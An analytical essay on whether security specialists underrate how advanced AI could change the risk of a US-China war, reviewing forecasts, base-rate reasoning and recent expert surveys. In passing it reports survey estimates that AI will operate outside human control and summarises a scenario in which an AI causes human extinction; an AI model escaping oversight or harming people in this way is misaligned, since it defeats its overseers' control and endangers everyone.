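# Do security experts underrate transformative technology shocks?

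## The dispute over war risk and the terms it uses

Specialists disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to bring the United States and China to war. Both countries have nuclear weapons and build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and they have a long-running dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the most advanced computer chips. The specialists reason from different starting points. People who study war and diplomacy mostly start with past crises between great powers (the strongest states of their day) and expect the restraints that worked then to work again. People who study AI mostly start with a technology they expect to arrive, work out what a state could do with it, and conclude that past crises are a poor guide. Some of them also say that security experts, as a profession, underrate how much a new technology can change relations between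 states.

### Who is on which side

Security specialists are scholars, officials and officers whose expertise is war, strategy, diplomacy or a region. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), by a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is a clear example of how many of them reason. Weisiger claims no ability to judge whether the world is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Weisiger supposes that AGI arrives and looks at what war has been like so far. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 rested on a deception that French and British generals might have seen through in time, so even a perfect strategist could only have picked the best available gamble. In Ukraine, each side counters the other's drones with jammers and netting. Weisiger concludes from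 cases like these that a war to stop a rival's AGI should be unlikely, as long as policymakers see things the same way.

Zachary Burdette and three co-authors at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined six ways in which AI might start a major war. It might shift the balance of power and tempt the stronger side to attack, frighten the weaker side into striking early, make aggression easier, cause upheaval at home that leaders try to deflect abroad, set off a crisis by accident, or give leaders bad advice. They judged all six unlikely to trigger such a war directly, because leaders usually manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further.

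AI-focused analysts study the development of advanced AI and reason from it to its effects on states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked at the AI company OpenAI, does this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues that a billion AI scientists and rapidly multiplying robot factories would lead within a few years to armed forces that no present-day military could resist and sensors that could find the quietest nuclear submarines. Miles Brundage, also formerly of OpenAI, compares the Cold War with the era of advanced AI in a volume of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Brundage argues that the Cold War became somewhat stable only after years in which both sides worked out concepts such as mutually assured destruction and their diplomats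 and officers learned to talk to each other. With AI, the strategic position could change within weeks or months, so the usual reasons for thinking that nobody will strike first are weaker.

Many people belong to both groups. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write from AI governance institutes but take most of their theory from international relations. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, address international relations scholars and criticise the field for focusing overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, which can do only particular tasks. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the Chinese technology specialist Paul Triolo treats AGI as apparently achievable, but thinks Washington's winner-takes-all view of the race is itself raising the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. *Strong Artificial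 Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for the military profession to prepare for AGI within a decade. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes a programme, begun in December 2023, in which technologists, diplomats and regional experts work on the same question.

Members of each group also disagree with one another. Patell and Guest say that writers on AI and war differ dramatically over how likely a state is to attack to stop a rival's AI. They put Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette's group at the low end. But one of Hendrycks's co-authors, Eric Schmidt, ran Google and later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Someone's profession is a fair clue to where their reasoning starts, but a much weaker clue to what they conclude.

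### Base rates, reference classes and breaks

The dispute over method is easier to see in an everyday example. Suppose a commuter's train has been late on 20 of the last 200 working days. The base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a chosen set of past cases, is 10 percent. Without other information, 10 percent is a sensible forecast of the chance that the train will be late tomorrow.

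Now suppose the weather service expects snow. The train was late on 10 of the 20 snowy days in the record, so a forecaster who counts only snowy days estimates a 50 percent chance of a delay. The set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable is called the reference class. Choosing it takes judgement, and here the choice changes the estimate fivefold.

Then the railway replaces its diesel engines with electric ones. Delays now come from power failures, so neither the 10 percent nor the 50 percent figure means much. The switch is a structural break, meaning a point at which the process producing events changes, making earlier data misleading.

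Forecasts of great-power war depend on which past cases the forecaster counts, and there are few to choose from. No crisis between nuclear-armed states since 1945 has led to all-out war, but many of the occasions since 1500 on which a rising state caught up with a leading one led to war. AI-focused analysts tend to reject both sets of cases because they expect AI to be a transformative technology shock, a new technology that changes military or economic power so fast that past patterns stop being a good guide.

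They may be right, but it is easy to claim a break. Railways often change their engines, timetables and managers, and many of these changes barely affect punctuality. A commuter who expects new engines to alter everything is therefore also relying on a base rate, the share of such changes that made a large difference, whether or not anyone has counted it. A break in one process also need not be a break in another. Weisiger grants that future wars will differ from past ones but maintains that "the lessons (and limits) of past wars will still apply".

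### Three kinds of forecast

A capability forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, and when. Brundage forecasts that by the end of 2027, unless people make serious efforts to prevent it, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than humans. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume, does not expect AGI before the 2030s. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero.

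Those three forecasts differ more in wording than they seem to. Brundage leaves out robots. Mueller's AGI must be able to improve itself without human help. Lindsay complains that definitions of AGI vary widely, and has in mind a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area. That is close to what others call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive domain. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, regards even that as a placeholder, since nobody can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Fearon would rather ask what such a system could *not* do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

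A conduct forecast is a prediction of how a technology will change the way armed forces fight. For example, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that warfare will probably shift towards large swarms of autonomous drones over the next several decades. Many conduct forecasts depend on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending under a given technology. Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves to better sensors and better-aimed fire. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI would favour attackers, for instance because it could help states or terrorists invent new biological weapons.

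A war forecast is a prediction that a technology will make war more or less likely. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that an intelligence explosion (a runaway loop in which AI systems build better AI systems) would probably raise the risk of war. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, by contrast sees the main danger in the uncertain years before AGI, and thinks AGI itself could help states predict one another's behaviour and avoid misunderstandings.

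Most war forecasts about AI concern preventive war, in which a state attacks to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller distinguishes this from pre-emption, in which a state strikes to get ahead of an enemy's attack. But Brundage uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to keep a rival from acquiring dangerous AI, which Mueller would call preventive.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that such a war would come. A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, for example because some of its missiles are on submarines that the attacker cannot find. The nuclear revolution is the thesis that major war between two states becomes irrational when both are vulnerable to such retaliation. Fearon points to North Korea, which none of the United States, China or South Korea can safely invade, even though its economy is minuscule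 beside theirs. In Fearon's account, war remains possible, but the contest changes from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, to an auction in which each side bids by taking nuclear risks.

To undo all this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely, because thousands of untested steps would have to go right and the other side could add decoys or smuggle bombs in. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make such a first strike possible. Mueller worries that leaders may attack because they falsely believe a rival is about to gain a crushing advantage.

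A person can be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about their consequences. Suppose that AI does everything Brundage predicts by the end of 2027, that governments have done little to slow it, and that no international crisis follows. Brundage would be right about capability but wrong about the consequences. Lindsay would probably have been wrong about capability. Weisiger, who made no capability forecast, would look right about war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development. That is a reason not to assume that people who correctly forecast AI's capabilities will also foresee what states do with them.

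Analysts can also study the risk of war without settling how capable AI will become. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask what would follow for war if "technology futurists are right" about AGI. An AI-focused analyst therefore cannot assume that a sceptical war forecaster has failed to grasp how powerful AI may become, because the forecaster may have granted that point.

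### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a large change that a forecaster failed to expect, and a false alarm is one that a forecaster expected but that did not come. The complaint against security specialists is about misses, and anyone can make it look strong by quoting generals who scoffed at a new weapon. But anyone can also quote enthusiasts whose wonder weapon changed very little, and neither set of quotations helps much in deciding who forecasts better.

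Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty new military technologies transforms war. A specialist who always predicts "no change" will be right nineteen times and miss the case that matters most, while an enthusiast who always predicts "transformation" will catch that case and raise nineteen false alarms. Which of them looks foolish depends on which technologies a history covers, but neither has any skill at telling the transformative one from the rest. Measuring skill requires counting both misses and false alarms, for both people, over the same cases. AI-focused analysts should be judged the same way, including on the transformations they have announced in the past.

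The errors also do different kinds of harm. A government that misses a real shock may end up in a war it took no steps to avoid, while a false alarm could help to cause a war. Weisiger thinks the pursuit of military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects, and Fearon warns against panic and dangerous policies in response to an advantage that is unlikely to exist. In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd say national security leaders should prepare to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about AI.

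It can be difficult to judge whether a warning was accurate, even in hindsight. Patell and Guest set out ways for the United States to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the United States took the advice and no war came, it would be hard to tell whether the precaution had worked or the warning had been a false alarm.

### Evidence that bears on the dispute

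Surveys of security professionals can show what they expect from AI and from war, and whether they expect any break with the past. But finding out whether they are right requires comparing their predictions with events.

The histories of airpower and nuclear weapons allow the comparison over decades, since many people published forecasts before anyone knew how the weapons would turn out. Selection bias is a danger because writers remember spectacular errors and forget dull, correct forecasts, so a count across a longer list of weapons would be useful. Drones in Ukraine provide a recent test of forecasts about how wars are fought, though only in one war.

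Scored forecasts, which compare probabilities stated in advance with what happened, are the cleanest measure of accuracy. They let researchers compare specialists of either kind with superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. But scored questions usually run for months or a few years, and great-power wars are far too rare to supply many.

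Comparative studies of weapons and war are the most directly relevant to war forecasts, because researchers can examine whether wars became more common after new weapons spread. But there have been few great-power wars, and new weapons tend to arrive alongside new alliances, ideologies and borders, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Bargaining theory, which treats war as a destructive failure to reach a deal, can show how a coming shift in power might lead even well-informed states to fight. Estimating how likely that is requires facts about particular governments and weapons that the theory does not supply.

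## What AI-focused analysts argue and what their argument assumes

People who complain that security specialists underrate transformative technology are making two claims, one about AI and one about the profession. The best-known essays on AI and war contain long arguments for the claim about AI but little about the profession. Most of the criticism of specialists comes from people who have worked in or around the American defence establishment.

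### A century of weapons in a decade

Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness depends on how quickly superintelligence would advance military technology. A country that falls behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can usually compensate in other areas. A rival's lead in superintelligence would be harder to offset, because it would speed up the invention of every kind of weapon at once. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the military progress of the 20th century, from horses and rifles to stealth and precision weapons, happening in less than ten years.

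Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead could matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If AI made military research ten times faster, a country could gain the same lead by being two or three calendar years ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might be enough in a very rapid intelligence explosion.

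The Gulf War analogy explains why a short lead could matter, but Iraq is a poor comparison for China. Weisiger draws a narrower lesson from America's later war in Iraq, which is that a military unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite one. He expects AGI to bring real but smaller gains against an advanced military that merely lacked it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, unlike China. Aschenbrenner argues that mouse-sized drones could find and sabotage a rival's nuclear forces, while robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Nobody has built these weapons, and the Gulf War provides no evidence that they can be built.

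Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to strike first because the leading state's advantage takes time to become unbeatable. For a short while, a state that is losing the race can still wreck its rival's computing clusters, and it knows that the chance will soon be gone. Forecasts at the time also put both AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan at about 2027, and Aschenbrenner sees "a real chance" that a world war will be the backdrop to the last stage of the race.

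*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's infrastructure, for example with a cyberweapon, but the rival would keep its nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could negate the deterrent too, perhaps by tracking every submarine in the ocean. A government that feared such a monopoly might sabotage or bomb the data centres where its rival was building the AI. The paper argues that this threat could also keep the peace, because powers that expect their rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance have little reason to attempt one. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

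*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, tells a similar story as fiction. In a passage that Lindsay quotes, defence officials are "seriously considering scenarios that were mere hypotheticals a year earlier", such as AI undermining nuclear deterrence or a six-month lead leaving an opponent defenceless against cyberattack. The scenario thus forecasts that security officials will be late to the subject. In its darker ending, however, an AI causes human extinction, which is a different disaster from a war between great powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, has since given a median date of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

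### Who accuses the specialists

Aschenbrenner mostly doesn't argue that security experts underrate transformative technology shocks. His essay's sharpest criticism on this point is of people in San Francisco who herald AGI but forget that it is a matter of national security. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI strategy to draw on the long history of security policy, which suggests they find that history useful.

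Teddy Collins comes closest to explicitly accusing security experts of underrating transformative technology shocks. Collins worked at the AI company DeepMind and then in the Biden White House, where Collins helped write a 2024 national security memorandum on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Collins described asking defence and intelligence officials about AI. They would agree that it was a very big deal, then name a well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 percent over the next 18 months. Collins thought they often overlooked less likely but much more transformative possibilities.

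Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy and the guest in that interview, illustrated this habit with the example of a law firm whose lawyers thought IBM's new personal computer would be great for word processing. People tend to ask how a new tool can help them do their old job, and armed forces likewise ask how AI can assist a pilot or an analyst. ChinaTalk's summary calls this "present bias", but Danzig is equally critical of people who put everything off to the future. In the 1990s, some members of the Joint Staff preferred not to vaccinate troops against anthrax until they had a vaccine against every biological threat, which Danzig regarded as a fantasy. He thinks waiting for AGI can become a similar excuse, and he doubts that AGI will arrive all at once and displace everything else.

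In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall (2025) said that many people in Washington are unaware of AGI or discount the possibility that it could come soon. He compared the danger to the failures of imagination before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001. He partly blamed AI researchers, who had long avoided the subject in Washington for fear of speeding up a race. Ben Zweibelson's criticism of military theorists in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* is closer to a criticism of their method. He says most of them assume that new technology changes how people fight but not the nature of war.

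Chorev and Predd of RAND instead criticize planning. They point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. In their view, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends beforehand but failed to plan for the worst forms those trends might take. A government can make this mistake even when its forecasters are good.

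Collins, Danzig and Beall were discussing how ready the government is for AI. None of them showed that specialists had underestimated the probability of a great-power war, or that they had done so by counting past crises. The full argument is a reconstruction, because reaching that conclusion requires combining these complaints with Aschenbrenner's reasoning about first strikes.

### Four premises

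The combined argument has four premises:

1. Security specialists estimate the risk of war by extrapolating from past crises.
2. Extrapolation misses structural breaks.
3. Advanced AI will be such a break.
4. The break will make war more likely.

The criticism of specialists holds only if all four assumptions are true. For example, if AI will bring a dangerous break with the past but specialists do not extrapolate from the past, the risk of war may be high, but the criticism of their method is wrong.

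Some specialists, including Weisiger and Burdette's group at RAND, clearly extrapolate from the past, but they mostly reason about causes and seldom just count crises. Weisiger, for example, says that no rational government would attempt a disarming nuclear strike if hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them. Weisiger extrapolates in expecting hiding to stay easier, which Aschenbrenner does not expect. Their disagreement is therefore largely about sensors and submarines, and a longer list of past crises would do little to settle it.

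History can also make a specialist more worried. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* starts from 1914, when Germany's railways and industry made its leaders overconfident about a quick victory over France, and warns that AI could tempt a future aggressor in the same way. The premise about extrapolation would be doubtful if surveys or interviews showed that historical reasoning produces high estimates about as often as low ones, or that specialists revise their estimates sharply when told to assume powerful AI.

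The best illustration of how extrapolation can fail comes from *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The paper describes a hypothetical analyst in 2010 or 2015 who predicts scientific progress by extending past trends. In a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would have taken until about 2045 to achieve that gain, which is between 15 and 16 doublings. AI also helped researchers find nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which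 would have taken 160 years at the old rate of about 2,500 a year.

These are large misses, but Generous and his colleagues chose the cases knowing how they had turned out. They do not list the fields where someone expected a leap and the trend continued. All three cases also concern what technology could do, not its effect on war. The premise that extrapolation misses breaks in a trend is true almost by definition, but it is no reason to trust the people who predict breaks unless their own record, including false alarms, is better than extrapolation's.

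AI-focused analysts also extrapolate, so much of the disagreement is over which trend to extend. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that past trends are often unreliable, but also cite trends in computing power as a reason to expect better AI. Beall told his audience that "if you extrapolate what's happening right now", raids on AI projects and attempts to assassinate leading researchers look like an obvious next step.

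Whether AI will abruptly change military power is a separate question. Pruet and his co-authors, who include one of the Los Alamos authors, consider a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the normal rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines and keep them in service until late in this century. Before the last one first went to sea, the science of detecting submarines would be fifty years ahead of the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

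The example depends entirely on the tenfold speed-up, which is an assumption. Faster discovery might also help the people who hide submarines. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they added that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret. Another reason for caution, given in Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, is that people also compared earlier technologies that are not themselves weapons to nuclear arms, and scholars judged those comparisons misleading. It would be evidence against the premise if AI took over much of military research but the leading country's advantage did not widen, either because testing and manufacturing took years or because rivals quickly copied the results.

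The last premise, that the break makes war more likely, is itself based on history. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* observes that great powers in fear of subjugation "have sometimes lashed out in preventive wars". This appeal to past cases comes from people who doubt that such cases are a good guide. It can still be reasonable if they explain why the fear of decline should carry over to the age of AI when the restraint of nuclear-armed governments should not.

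The argument that competition over AI could lead to war depends heavily on how large an advantage governments expect AI to bring. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance that a state which alone develops superintelligence gains a decisive advantage at more than 50 percent. No treaty could bind such a state afterwards, so its rivals might prefer to fight beforehand. One reader, who said they had studied the question for some time, replied that they would put the chance below 10 percent and that governments would probably be sceptical too. The premise that rivals would fight beforehand would fail if comparative studies found that nuclear-armed states usually let rivals overtake them, even quickly, without attacking. AI-focused analysts also have a weaker record on political questions than on technical ones. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found Aschenbrenner's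 forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

### Accepting the shock need not raise the estimate

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let s be the chance of a transformative technology shock over some fixed period, w1 the chance of a great-power war if the shock comes, and w0 the chance of one if it does not. Then:

P(war) = s·w1 + (1 − s)·w0

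The numbers in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| View | s | w1 | w0 | P(war) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shock is unlikely but would be dangerous | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| A shock is likely and would be dangerous | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.155 |
| A shock is likely but would add little danger | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| No shock will come, but ordinary politics is dangerous | 0 | any | 0.20 | 0.200 |

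AI-focused analysts want specialists to raise s, the probability of a shock, from 0.10 to 0.70. When w1 is 0.20, this more than doubles the risk. But a specialist who accepts a 70 percent chance of a shock and puts w1 at 0.06 gets a risk of 0.057, which is lower than the risk for someone who puts s at 0.10 and w1 at 0.20.

This is because the formula equals w0 + s·(w1 − w0), so the chance of a shock, s, matters only in proportion to the gap between w1 and w0. If the gap is 0.15, raising s by ten percentage points adds 1.5 points to the risk of war, but if the gap is 0.01, it adds only 0.1 points. If AGI helped states avoid misunderstandings, as Kreps thinks it might, w1 could even be below w0, and a higher chance of a shock would then lower the risk of war.

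Preventive war complicates the calculation. The attack that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would come before the shock and, if successful, might prevent it. If it did, the war would count towards w0, along with wars unrelated to AI. Leaders might also start a war because they feared a shock that was never coming. A forecaster therefore cannot take w0 directly from the record of crises before AI, even if s is very small.

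### The specialists' replies

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI near zero, even by 2041, arguing that computers lack the judgement to decide what is worth fighting for. Sensors can observe a battlefield, automated weapons can act on it, and AI can fill in missing data, but people still have to make that decision. Lindsay thinks this judgement remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age, and that automating the rest makes war depend on people even more. Lindsay also suspects the motives behind warnings about AI, since AI companies and defence contractors both gain when officials fear losing a race.

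Even if Lindsay is right about judgement, s could be well above zero, because a shock does not require a single system that beats people at everything. A machine that found submarines could cause a shock without caring about anything. The suspicion about motives is fair and is a reason to check the warnings, but it cannot show that they are false.

Lindsay doesn't think the world is safe either. For 2027, Lindsay worries about a bitter American election season, China's maturing preparations for a war over Taiwan, a smouldering nuclear crisis over Ukraine, and perhaps a financial crash when investors lose faith in AI. In the formula, these dangers mean a high w0. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, written from the AI side, similarly argues that a war over Taiwan could start before either government takes AGI seriously. It cites China's invasion barges and landing exercises,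 and criticizes AI forecasters for tending to assume that such a war would be about AI.

Weisiger argues that w1 is low and does not dispute s. In war, each side tries to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses. An early military AGI might have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit. It would have no reliable way to hack a system that is physically cut off from outside networks. Drones and other machines would not last long under modern firepower, so the rate of factory production would limit the speed of conquest. Winning battles would not be enough, since the United States could not impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq despite its ample military power there.

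The point about conquest is the strongest of these, but it only partly answers Aschenbrenner. A state can fear a rival that could destroy its armed forces even if the rival could never govern its people. Aschenbrenner also expects robot factories to remove the limit on supply. If they were built soon, Weisiger's argument about replacement would be much weaker, but the argument about politics would still hold.

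Weisiger does allow for danger if leaders believe exaggerated claims about AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from that possibility in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race, and they want to deter attacks by making the AI industry better able to survive them. Both are security specialists at RAND, and their proposal makes sense only if AGI is worth planning for.

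Other security institutions have taken up the subject. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers by Kreps and colleagues from experts on both AI and war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, followed in August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes, a specialist in Indo-Pacific security, sets out how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. This work makes it hard to say that the profession is ignoring AGI, although a few reports reveal little about what most of its members think. CNAS itself concedes part of the complaint in *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its recent work, which notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has had less rigorous attention than the question of whether anyone will achieve it.

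## Surveys of what security professionals expect from AI and from war

Three American think tanks have recently asked large groups of people who work on security and foreign policy about AI, war or both. If these specialists simply extended the past, they would expect AI to advance slowly and great powers to stay at peace, but most of the answers were very different. However, the respondents are an unrepresentative sample of the profession, and few of the questions were about the kind of war that AI-focused analysts fear most.

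### When they expect AGI

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST invited 350 people to take the survey, and 111 completed it between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. Some were retired generals or former under secretaries.

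IST asked its respondents when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess was 2032. 63 percent expected such a system by that year, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said AI would never reach it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. Lindsay, who puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, would be an outlier in this group, but a few respondents shared Lindsay's suspicions and complained that companies bend the definition of AGI to attract investment.

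The Atlantic Council's annual survey of strategists and foresight practitioners got a somewhat more cautious answer. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58 percent of the 447 respondents expected AGI by 2036. The survey ran from November 14 to December 5, 2025, about half a year before IST's. AI improved a good deal in between, which may explain part of the gap. IST also picked people who follow AI closely.

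One part of the IST survey directly supports Teddy Collins's complaint about officials. IST asked what the US national security community most fails to understand about AI, and respondents most often said that it underestimates the pace of change. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and another thought the community "does not yet feel the AGI".

The respondents were well placed to know, but they were describing their colleagues, and the question was worded as if a gap existed. Some respondents saw errors in both directions. One said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment. The survey's evidence about capability forecasts therefore consists of the respondents' own dates, which are early, and their second-hand reports about everyone else.

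### Whether they expect AI to bring war

Fifty-four percent of IST's respondents said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent said it would reduce the risk, and 27 percent were uncertain. Most of the 12 percent who chose "other" said the effect would depend on factors such as how the two countries used AI and which of them was ahead.

Escalation is a looser word than war. It could mean a collision at sea that turns into a month of threats. A different IST question, about how AI will reshape conflict, came closer to a war forecast, and there the respondents were much less sure:

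| Effect of AI on conflict | Share of IST respondents |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 32% |
| New great-power conflict | 23% |
| More frequent regional conflicts | 19% |
| No significant change | 15% |

Expecting AGI soon did not lead most of these respondents to name great-power conflict as its main effect. Although 80 percent expected AGI by 2035, 23 percent chose great-power conflict. Even if everyone in that 23 percent also expected AGI by 2035, more than half of all respondents expected it by then without choosing great-power conflict. The comparison is rough, since not everyone answered every question. Some of those who chose another answer may still have thought such a conflict fairly likely, because they could choose only one answer, and the most common was "unsure".

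The security professionals surveyed do not seem complacent. Their median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Their fears about war mostly concerned accidents and haste. The military risk they ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle. Those who answered the optional questions on nuclear weapons feared an accident more than a deliberate attack.

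Respondents to a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had similar worries. CFR collected 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, 237 of which covered every section. In a question printed in *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked whether "AI integration into military systems" makes great-power conflict more or less likely by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* that the experts thought it makes conflict more likely. The experts' reasons included loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions that lead to miscalculation.

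However, CFR asked people to rank only four sources of escalation risk: autonomous weapons without adequate human control, AI-accelerated intelligence and cyberattacks, misread signals in a crisis, and competitive pressure to deploy AI recklessly. The list omitted preventive war, the danger at the centre of Aschenbrenner's argument and of Superintelligence Strategy, so an expert who thought that China might bomb American data centres to stop an intelligence explosion had no option that fitted. CFR also asked about AI in military systems rather than AGI, which could upset the balance of power before any army had adopted it.

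CFR asked how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, which matters a great deal for preventive war. On a scale from two or three actors to dozens, 46 percent of respondents leaned toward few and 54 percent toward many, with only 10 percent near the middle. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that one camp expects progress to keep depending on enormous computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap.

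If dozens of actors can build advanced AI, no single state is likely to gain the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, and bombing one rival's data centres would achieve much less. An expert in the second camp therefore has a reason unrelated to past crises to doubt the preventive-war story. Age seems to matter, since 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, against 32 percent of those aged 65 or older. This is a disagreement about AI, in which older experts may be underrating the cost of staying at the frontier or younger ones may be overrating it.

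### Who answered

The IST sample doesn't represent the whole profession well. It was a convenience sample, which IST recruited through its own networks and by asking participants to suggest others. All of them were based in the United States, and some 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Technology or technology policy was an area of expertise for 55 percent, compared with 35 percent for defence and 28 percent for diplomacy. IST probably didn't invite the kind of officials Collins complained about.

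The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and has published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and there is no sign that they did. Selection bias is a more likely problem, because someone who thinks AGI is hype has little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about losing control of it, even for the $150 that IST offered.

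Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge most of this and warn that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue. The foreword, by the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive Philip Reiner, however, presents the sample size as a protection against bias in either direction, but a thousand people from the same networks would be biased the same way as a hundred.

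Some of IST's public claims also went beyond its data. At the launch event, which Mauro describes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent, so the respondents were neither confident nor in agreement.

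CFR surveyed a broader group, made up of its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave their profession, 28 percent worked mainly in international relations or security studies and 17 percent in AI or computer science. About 84 percent were based in North America, and 41 percent were 65 or older. Only 39 percent rated their knowledge of AI at four or five out of five, compared with 73 percent for international relations, which makes the group closer to the profession the critics have in mind.

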